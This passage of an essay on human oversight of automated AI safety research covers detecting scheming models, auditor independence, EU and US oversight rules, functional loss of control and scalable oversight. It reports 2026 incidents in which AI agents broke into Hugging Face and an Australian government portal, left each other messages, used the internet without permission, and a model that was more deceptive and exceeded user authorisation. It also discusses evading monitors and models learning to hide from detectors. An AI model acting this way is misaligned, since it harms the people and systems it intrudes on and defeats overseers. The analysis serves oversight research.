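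That answers part of Yudkowsky's challenge, because experiments can correct people's mistakes in a way that their own ratings can't. But Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many results into one judgement of risk, which is the step that went wrong with the ten papers. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first generation of automated researchers without much help from AI. If they did need a lot of help, it would have to come from something other than the system they were assessing.

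Like Greenblatt, he expects commercial pressure to help, since companies also want AI to do work that is hard to grade, such as science and business planning. But any solutions could come too late. A company can also try again after wasting a training run on a misjudged idea for a better model, but it might not get another chance after misjudging a dangerous model.

### When to hand over the research

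Clymer sets two conditions for letting AI agents take over a piece of safety work from people. First, the agents must be better than those people at everything the work requires, as shown by months of use and deliberate attempts to make them fail. Second, they must be at least as trustworthy as those people, and stay that way until the work is finished. The standard is comparative because human researchers also make mistakes and seek approval. Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to verify.

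A developer could hand over the research to AI without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much as 5,000 people could do in eight-hour shifts. A human might still approve each new model, but would have little idea whether the research behind it was sound. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* points out that developers can defer to AI on some tasks while keeping control of others, and that this will probably matter well before they defer on everything. Deferring on only some tasks would at least let them start with the ones they can check.

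In reply to Yudkowsky, Clymer suggested moving in small steps. An AI system that faithfully imitates a good researcher for three months of work could help build one that does so for six months, and so on up to many years. He argued that because each step is small, a successor that suddenly behaved very differently would probably have been pretending to be safe. People would therefore mainly have to make sure that the early systems weren't pretending, and could then rely on those systems to check their successors.

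Other commenters objected that many short pieces of work don't add up to a long one, and that a combination of safe parts isn't always safe. Clymer agreed that the method in his example was probably very inefficient, and said he expects developers to instead train the first such systems mostly on tasks with known answers. His critics replied that this relies on the hope that good performance on checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones.

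### Evidence from outside the circle

Formal proof is the strongest evidence where people can get it, because a simple program can check every step even if an untrusted AI system wrote the proof. The proof has to be machine-checkable, since AI systems have also written compelling proofs in ordinary prose that turned out to be false. But a proof establishes only the exact statement proved. One could prove that a program never deletes files outside a certain folder. It is much harder to turn "this model won't deceive people" into a precise mathematical statement, and it would also be hard to check whether somebody had done so correctly.

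Using models from different developers should help if they have different blind spots. In the example of the ten papers, suppose five depended on one theory and five on an unrelated one, and each theory had a 20% chance of being wrong. Together the papers would multiply the odds of safety by about 11 instead of 2.4. Litvak's test provides some evidence for this benefit, since the AI reviewers together caught many more of the planted errors than the best of them did alone.

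But different models can fail in the same way. A few of Litvak's errors were missed by every system. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had nearly all the same failures as Anthropic's model. A team can measure the overlap by planting errors and recording which ones each system misses. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same errors.

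For harder judgements, people can test AI systems on questions whose answers they already know. Clymer suggests removing a year of safety research from a model's training data and seeing whether the model can rediscover it. Carlsmith proposes a similar test of human judges, in which physicists who don't know string theory would try to reproduce recent results in the field with the help of an AI that hadn't seen them. He would also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, since conceptual research has few agreed answers.

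These tests can put an upper bound on a system's likely error rate on similar questions. If a system judged 100 such cases without a mistake, one could be fairly confident that its error rate on cases of that kind was below about 3%. But the next generation of models may raise questions unlike any that people have answered. To see how well a system copes with such questions, researchers can train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it succeeds, that is a reason to expect it to do reasonably well on problems slightly too hard for them to check, but weaker evidence about problems far harder than that.

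Developers also have to avoid training models to pass the tests. One of Clymer's critics asked what a developer should do after detecting a scheming model, since training it to pass the detector may teach it to hide. Another commenter suggested discarding the model and training a new one differently. Suppose half of all training methods produce a scheming model, and the detector catches 90% of these with no false alarms. If the developer discards every model that fails, about 9% of those that pass will be schemers. If it instead trains the failing models until they pass, as many as half of all the models could still be schemers, and the detector would no longer catch them. Discarding models is safer, but a developer that tries enough of them will eventually find a schemer that passes.

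Finally, people can check some of the research themselves. It would help if agents had to write each step so that a reader could check it separately, and if people picked the steps at random instead of letting an agent choose. But people can check only a small share of the work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at a time. The company's automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every 1,000, so people see about one transcript in every one to two million this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the main constraint on the company's programming.

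Spot checks are also much better at finding errors in single papers than at finding errors in how an assessment combines them. A person who picked two of the ten reassuring papers and checked every line might find nothing wrong with either. To find the problem, she would have to notice what all ten assumed and find a way to test it.

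## Whether regulators, auditors and the public can judge safety claims

Perhaps only a few hundred people need to be able to spot what ten papers have in common. Societies already divide expert labour like this in engineering, medicine, finance and many other fields. The public's ability to judge AI could therefore decline considerably without weakening human oversight, as long as a small group of specialists stayed competent and had the power to act.

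Very small groups have already done useful work that did not need a well-informed public. METR's *Updates* record that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found vulnerabilities at OpenAI in three weeks.

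Specialists disagree, so outsiders have to choose which of them to believe. For example, METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disputes Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. A senator who read both documents would have to decide how much weight to give each, without time to become an expert before the next vote. More reliable specialists wouldn't help her if she trusted the wrong ones.

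### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without learning the subject. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. He was writing about human experts who did their own thinking, and some of this evidence becomes much weaker if the experts all rely on the same AI system.

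A novice can judge some arguments directly. METR complained that Anthropic surveyed too few of its staff, for example, and a senator can see why that matters. Goldman calls such statements exoteric, and calls statements that only a specialist can assess esoteric. When an argument is mostly esoteric, a novice can still watch how experts debate it. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less trust in quick, smooth answers, because a practised debater can give them without knowing much.

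With AI, an expert who knows little can produce a fluent reply to every objection in seconds. If two experts use the same model in a debate, observers may learn almost nothing about either of them. Lange adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn people when a human expert doesn't know enough.

Counting how many experts agree can mislead even without AI. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. A hundred of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Even if followers sometimes disagree with him, their agreement adds nothing if it is just as likely when he is wrong as when he is right. Ten safety researchers who ask the same model and accept its answer are in much the same position. A researcher who looks for reasons the model might be wrong, and agrees only after ruling them out, does add evidence. But a senator who sees ten signatures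 on a letter has no easy way to find out how each signer reached the conclusion.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about followers does not always hold. If the followers chose their guru carefully, for example, their choice is evidence that he is reliable. If ten researchers had each tested several models and picked the same one, the senator would likewise have some reason to think that model is reliable, but she still shouldn't count its answer to her question as ten separate answers.

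Ratings let outsiders rely on people who can assess expertise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A journalist who couldn't assess a safety framework could use those grades. However, Anthropic earned its grade partly through transparency, and a company can be open about safety methods that don't work. Outsiders can also rely on credentials. Goldman says that if an expert has proved her ability, a novice can infer that the people she trained are competent too. The programming experiment with Trio suggests that this inference is less secure if an AI system did much of the trainees' work.

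The senator can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. This may not all be bias, since companies might sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Funding will still be a useful clue when experts use AI, but it won't reveal a bias in the model. Two earlier studies suggested that some versions of Claude were slightly too favourable to Anthropic. If so, a critic with no ties to the company could end up with the same bias by using Claude for her analysis. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect.

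Goldman considers track records the most promising way for novices to judge experts. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer who keeps getting eclipses right without learning any astronomy. This works even if every astronomer uses the same AI, because people can check the predictions against the sky. However, the record would reflect the astronomer and her AI together, so it might be a poor guide to how she would do with a different model.

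Safety claims are harder to score than eclipse predictions. If one new model in 50 is dangerous, an expert who declares every model safe without looking has about a 67% chance of being right 20 times in a row. A more useful record would come from predictions that are harder to get right by guessing, such as how often a model will break a particular rule over the next six months. Goldman makes a similar point about doctors and rocket scientists, who are unlikely to succeed by luck because they have to find one right answer among a great many wrong ones.

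METR has begun to build such a record. In May 2026 it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research, and in November it estimated that one was under way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. But the estimate that seems to vindicate METR's objection is its own, and McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make the work harder to check. The blogger Zvi also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

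Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" because novices can sometimes choose well between experts but often lack the evidence to do so. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement. If Goldman is right, a society with a few competent specialists also needs ways to give everyone else evidence about who those specialists are.

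### What European law asks of overseers

The law can require competent overseers, so that the public doesn't have to identify them. The European Union's AI Act attempts this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. According to Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

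The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Suppose a company appoints an experienced recruiter to oversee its screening system in 2028. Five years later she is still in the job but has hardly assessed an application herself in that time. The Act sets no minimum amount of practice and requires no test without the AI, unlike the American rules for reactor operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that Article 14 and the AI literacy requirement in Article 4 largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. A regulator could interpret "necessary competence" as a continuing duty, but would then have to decide how to measure competence. An inspector can easily confirm that the company has a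 stop button, a named overseer and a training record, but would have to test the recruiter to find out whether she would notice a bad rejection.

European data protection law is a partial precedent. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and according to the World Economic Forum article, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around the restriction. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Gaube and colleagues warn that without such a standard, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it.

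Articles 14 and 26 also do little to help anyone judge whether a new general-purpose model is safe to release. The Act deals with the developers of such models separately, and the EU's AI Office supervises them. The World Economic Forum article claims that the office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, because they have the knowledge it needs. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is. Former employees of AI companies may be good inspectors because they know which records exist and which questions are awkward, but they may also still hold the companies' assumptions.

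### Who chooses the auditor

The United States relies more on promises. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to supervise all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

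After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. The companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the second date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't help an outsider judge whether the auditor is any good.

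The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further in September 2026, when they pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By Goldman's standards, Accenture's ties to Anthropic are a good reason to trust its findings less than those of an equally skilled evaluator without them.

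Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*), although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

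This is a change from a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

OpenAI's own version of embedded evaluation is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
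- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators far less access than employees have. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain staff, and won't check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents this as a first phase, so the terms may improve. But relations with outside evaluators have been tense. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers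 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Six people and 30,000 agents

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom US regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the numbers support him, since Anthropic's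 busiest internal platform has some 30,000 agents at work, or about 5,000 for each evaluator. METR has succeeded in getting past monitoring systems, but finding one way past a monitor takes much less work than showing that nothing has gone wrong anywhere.

Evaluation organizations are growing. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But more money won't quickly produce more people who can judge a safety case, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

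The obvious way for six people to get through the work is to use AI. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". An evaluator that depends on this free access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It may also check a developer's work with the same models the developer used to produce it.

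### What an audit adds when both sides use the same AI

An auditor can check whether a company did what it claims. She can ask for the original transcripts, interview staff, and look for tests the company ran but left out of its report. These checks are valuable even if she and the company use the same AI, because much of the evidence comes from people and records.

She can also check whether the company is right that its model is safe, and here using the same AI matters much more. Goldman's analysis of the guru and his followers gives the value of her agreement. Once the developer has called a model safe, an auditor who agrees multiplies the odds that it is safe by

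P(she agrees, if the developer is right) / P(she agrees, if the developer is wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider is initially 80% confident that a model is safe. The developer calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. One possible auditor is just as accurate, and her mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. Another relies heavily on the developer's AI, so when the developer calls a model safe, she agrees 98% of the time if the model is safe and 90% of the time if it is unsafe.

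| What the outsider hears | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Developer calls it safe | 92.7% |
| Independent auditor agrees | 97.6% |
| Auditor with the developer's AI agrees | 93.2% |
| Independent auditor disagrees | 47.5% |
| Auditor with the developer's AI disagrees | 71.7% |

If the independent auditor agrees that the model is safe, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 7.3% to 2.4%. If the auditor who uses the same AI as the developer agrees, the chance barely changes. Her objections are still worth taking seriously, but she objects to only one in ten of the unsafe models that the developer has passed, compared with seven in ten for the independent auditor.

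Auditors can avoid this while still using AI. They could use a different company's model, though the two models might make some of the same mistakes, or have people judge a random sample of the evidence first. If they published which systems they used for which parts of the work, the senator could better judge whether she was hearing two opinions or one. The accord specifies no testing method, so for now the companies and their auditors can decide whether to do any of this.

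## How an unnoticed fault becomes a loss of control

An auditor who repeats a developer's mistake leaves the fault in place, but the fault leads to a loss of control only if something stops people from correcting it later. All large programs contain unnoticed faults, and people usually fix them once they cause trouble.

Correcting a fault in an AI system takes four steps. People have to notice the fault, agree that it is one, be able to act, and be able to manage without the system while they repair or replace it. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance of completing all four is about 66%. If weaker judgement lowers each chance to 80%, the overall chance falls to about 41%.

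### How weaker judgement affects each step

People with weaker judgement notice fewer faults, and they notice the rest later. The delay can be expensive even when people have complete authority over the system. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as evidence that a single bad change can do severe harm under ordinary oversight.

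People find it harder to agree when nobody understands the system well. Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's network starts moving files in an unusual way. One engineer thinks it is breaking its rules, and another thinks it has found a faster route. If neither can tell who is right, they will probably let it continue, because stopping it has obvious drawbacks and the danger is only suspected. They could ask the agent, but it might give a convincing explanation either way.

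People can act on a fault only if they have the authority and know what to switch off. An agent may have started other agents or left behind code that runs without it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the person who reviews a system's outputs from the person who can block its actions or take it offline. If these are different people, the one who can intervene has to understand the reviewer's warning well enough to act on it.

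### When the off switch costs too much to use

The fourth step depends on whether people can still do the system's work. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check prescriptions and begins to suspect that it has a serious fault. If the fault is real, leaving the system on will do $10 million worth of harm. Switching it off is worthwhile if

P(fault is real) > cost of switching off / harm avoided

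If the pharmacists can check prescriptions themselves, switching off might cost $100,000 in overtime. The hospital should then do it as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. If the pharmacists are badly out of practice and the hospital would have to turn patients away, switching off might cost $5 million, and the chance would have to exceed 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

So the hospital that has lost the skill needs much stronger evidence before switching the system off, and it is worse at getting that evidence because its pharmacists can no longer easily tell whether the system is wrong. If switching off cost $12 million, the hospital would do better to keep running a system it knew was faulty. Its director would still be legally and technically able to switch the system off, but she would have no good reason to do so.

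This dependence need not last. The hospital could retrain its pharmacists or buy a system from another supplier. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A hospital would rarely reach that point, because other hospitals and suppliers could help it. A whole society that depended on similar AI systems would have less outside help.

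### Losing control of an aligned model

Barrett and colleagues describe how an AI company could become dependent in this way. They were reviewing Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it wasn't good enough at acting secretly or understanding its own situation. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. Among other things, they looked for ways that a model used inside the company could cause severe harm without those abilities.

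One way people can lose control begins when a team uses a model to save a little time on low-risk jobs, such as testing code and writing documentation. The model does them well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less. It then takes over work that senior engineers used to do, and eventually it writes most of the new software or automates much of the research on new models. Meanwhile, people understand less and less of what it is doing.

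Barrett and colleagues argue that people control a system only if they understand what state it is in and can intervene when it departs from its task. As their understanding declines, they lose the ability to recognise that something has gone wrong, and their safety measures become unsuited to software or research they no longer fully understand. The review calls this "functional loss of control" and says it can happen even if the model stays aligned. The model only needs to be able to act on its own, which companies want from it anyway. It doesn't need to be deceptive or to know much about its situation.

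The reviewers consider this "highly plausible" without robust oversight, because organisations have drifted into failure even in industries with decades of experience managing dangerous systems. They are less worried that a misaligned model would deliberately weaken the company's defences, and rate the plausibility of that as low to moderate, though rising.

This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The reviewers developed these scenarios in group discussions and did not give a probability. They had little contact with DeepMind and did not know in detail how it oversees its models, so they could not say whether its oversight is strong enough to prevent the drift.

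Functional loss of control is also less serious than being unable to stop a system whose behaviour people would reject. If the model is aligned, people may find little to reject in its behaviour. But an aligned model can still make serious mistakes, and its successor may not be aligned. Barrett and colleagues class this scenario as a precursor and treat lost understanding mainly as a risk multiplier, which makes later harm more likely by weakening the defences against it.

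### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had noticed signs of trouble well before it understood them. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alarm on 5 July led OpenAI to take one compromised system offline, but the company resumed the tests two days later.

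The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after another alarm. It then stopped the tests, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

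In this case, people found it easier to notice that something was happening than to agree on what it meant. They responded to the company's alarm but misjudged how serious the problem was. The people in charge of the response also didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although another team had seen some in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack, which came from later tests.

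OpenAI also took some time to switch everything off. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July the company found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI took much longer to notice another intrusion. On 19 June, one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics while researching public spending on medicines. The agent reached some non-public files. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10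 September. The agency didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

None of these accounts attributes the delays to lost expertise. OpenAI told Australia it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The prime minister said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company's procedures were not good enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government's inbox also contributed to the delays, because staff checked it once a day and it attracted hoaxes.

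The people on call in June may have lacked a skill that nobody had yet had a chance to learn, though this is speculation. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so few people can have practised recognising the signs. That would be a relative decline, not a loss of skill. Outside investigators have not settled the question, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

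Other events show that people could still correct faults. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company shelved the model because internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI did so even though the model was in some ways better. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult.

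OpenAI also responded much faster when another agent got onto the internet during training on 20 September. Mint reports that OpenAI then paused training, testing and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Australian portal, 19 June | Up to 8 weeks | Emailed the agency 4 weeks later |
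| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 7 to 9 days | Stopped the tests at once and all use of the main model 5 days later |
| Training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | Stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |

The trend is encouraging, but people hear about quickly detected incidents first. If another incident had begun on 20 September and its victim had taken as long to hear about it as the victim of the Australian incident did, the news would not have arrived until mid-December.

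The fourth step was also easy for OpenAI because no customers depended on the models involved. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, and GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released. These events show that a company can stop a model that nobody needs yet, but they are weaker evidence that it could withdraw one that millions of people use or one that runs the company's own security monitoring.

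### Limits, alarms and the power to stop

People control many things that they don't understand. Someone who knows nothing about electricity can rely on a circuit breaker, which cuts the current when it goes above a set level. Perhaps people could control AI in the same way, by limiting what it can do, setting off an alarm when it does something suspicious, and keeping the power to stop it. They could then lose a lot of their understanding and still be in control.

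OpenAI's plans after the July attack rely heavily on such safeguards. It is tightening the limits on what its research models can reach, and AI monitors now review more of the models' reasoning and actions. If staff who receive a serious alarm can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Staff therefore no longer have to understand a problem before they stop it. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened than for a new one.

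These devices reduce how much people need to understand, but someone still has to set them. An electrician can choose a circuit breaker to suit the wiring because the wiring's capacity stays the same, whereas AI models become more capable every few months. OpenAI says its controls before July reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, but the agents could do more than those controls were designed to handle. A limit therefore works only as long as someone can judge what the next model will be able to do.

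Someone also has to interpret the alarms. The alarm on 27 June worked, but the people who investigated it let the test continue. The 30-minute rule should help, but how often it stops work needlessly depends on the staff's skill. If there are 100 false alarms a week, staff who can clear 95 of them within half an hour will pause work needlessly five times, while staff who can clear only 60 will do so 40 times. Managers of the less skilled staff will soon want to relax the rule or make the alarm less sensitive.

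Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than human employees. People who must interpret alarms one case at a time could therefore be overwhelmed when the alarms matter most.

The biggest gap is that some faults don't set off any alarm. People can define some boundaries in advance, such as a ban on breaking into another company's computers, and detect when an agent crosses them. But an agent can honestly but wrongly conclude that its successor is safe while staying on its own computer, using only the files it is allowed to use, and submitting its report on time. Somebody has to understand the research to catch that fault. Limits and alarms therefore work well against dangerous actions but poorly against bad judgements about hard-to-check tasks. They would still limit the damage if a release team acted on such a report and the new model then did something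 visibly dangerous.

### If AI improves faster than skills fade

AI may also improve so fast that people fall behind it long before their own skills have faded much. The length of task that models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continued, models could complete tasks 64 times as long after two years, while an expert who lost 10% of her skill a year would have lost only 19%. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

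Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than that capacity. They point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. A gap that stays the same could also be dangerous already.

How much skill loss matters depends on how quickly it uses up the margin. Suppose a reviewer's skill exceeds the difficulty of the work by 3 units. In the simple formula used earlier for skill and difficulty, she misses about 5% of flaws. She will miss half of them once the margin is gone. If her skill falls by 0.1 units a year, the time this takes depends on how fast the work gets harder:

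| How fast the work gets harder | Time until she misses half, if her skill is steady | Time until she misses half, if her skill fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year | 3 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.3 units a year | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.1 units a year | 30 years | 15 years |

Keeping her in practice gains only about three months if the work gets harder quickly, but 15 years if it gets harder slowly. So the objection is largely right if AI keeps improving very fast and skills fade slowly, and largely wrong if AI progress slows. All the rates in the table are invented, and nobody knows how quickly safety research will become harder to judge.

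Judgement can also decline faster than an expert forgets. The Polish endoscopists may have started to look less carefully within three months of getting AI. A team can lose years of experience in a week if its best reviewer leaves and her replacement has always relied on AI. If such changes reduced a team's ability by 0.5 units a year, the team would miss half of all flaws after two years instead of three, even with the fastest progress in the table. That year could matter if a company decided during it whether to hand its safety research over to AI.

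Fast progress also leaves less time to recover. A company that discovers it has lost a skill may need a year to retrain people, and by then the models they learned on could be several generations old.

Companies might also slow down. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI as doubting that the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace. A slowdown would make human skill more valuable because people could use it for longer before the work became too hard for them. It would achieve less if people forgot how to check the work in the meantime. Without a slowdown, reviewers could not keep up through practice alone. They would also need tools that improved their judgement about as fast as the work got harder.

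## AI assistance that helps people judge AI work

Tools that improve human judgement as fast as AI improves would probably have to be AI systems themselves. A programmer who would never find a certain bug in 10,000 lines of code may need only a minute to confirm it once a model flags the line. With enough help like this, people could become better judges of AI work even while losing some of their unaided skill. Methods that use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone are called scalable oversight.

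### One flawed answer, three ways to catch it

Suppose a release team asks an AI system whether a change in training has made a model more honest. The system says it has, because the old model lied in 110 of 1,000 test conversations and the new one lied in only 66. In some of the conversations, the tester put the model under pressure to lie. The (invented) results were:

| Conversations | Old model | New model |
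|---|---|---|
| Without pressure | 10 lies in 500 (2%) | 36 lies in 900 (4%) |
| Under pressure | 100 lies in 500 (20%) | 30 lies in 100 (30%) |
| All | 110 lies in 1,000 (11%) | 66 lies in 1,000 (6.6%) |

The conclusion is wrong, even though the totals are right. The new model lied more often both with and without pressure, and its total is lower only because testers rarely put it under pressure.

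In critique, another model looks for faults in the answer and describes them to the reviewer. Here it might point out that the two models took different tests, and suggest comparing their rates under pressure. The reviewer opens the data, finds rates of 20% and 30%, and rejects the answer. She had to confirm the problem but didn't have to think of it. Critique works only if the critic can find the fault and the reviewer can tell real faults from imaginary ones. For example, the critic might also claim, plausibly but wrongly, that 1,000 conversations are too few to show anything.

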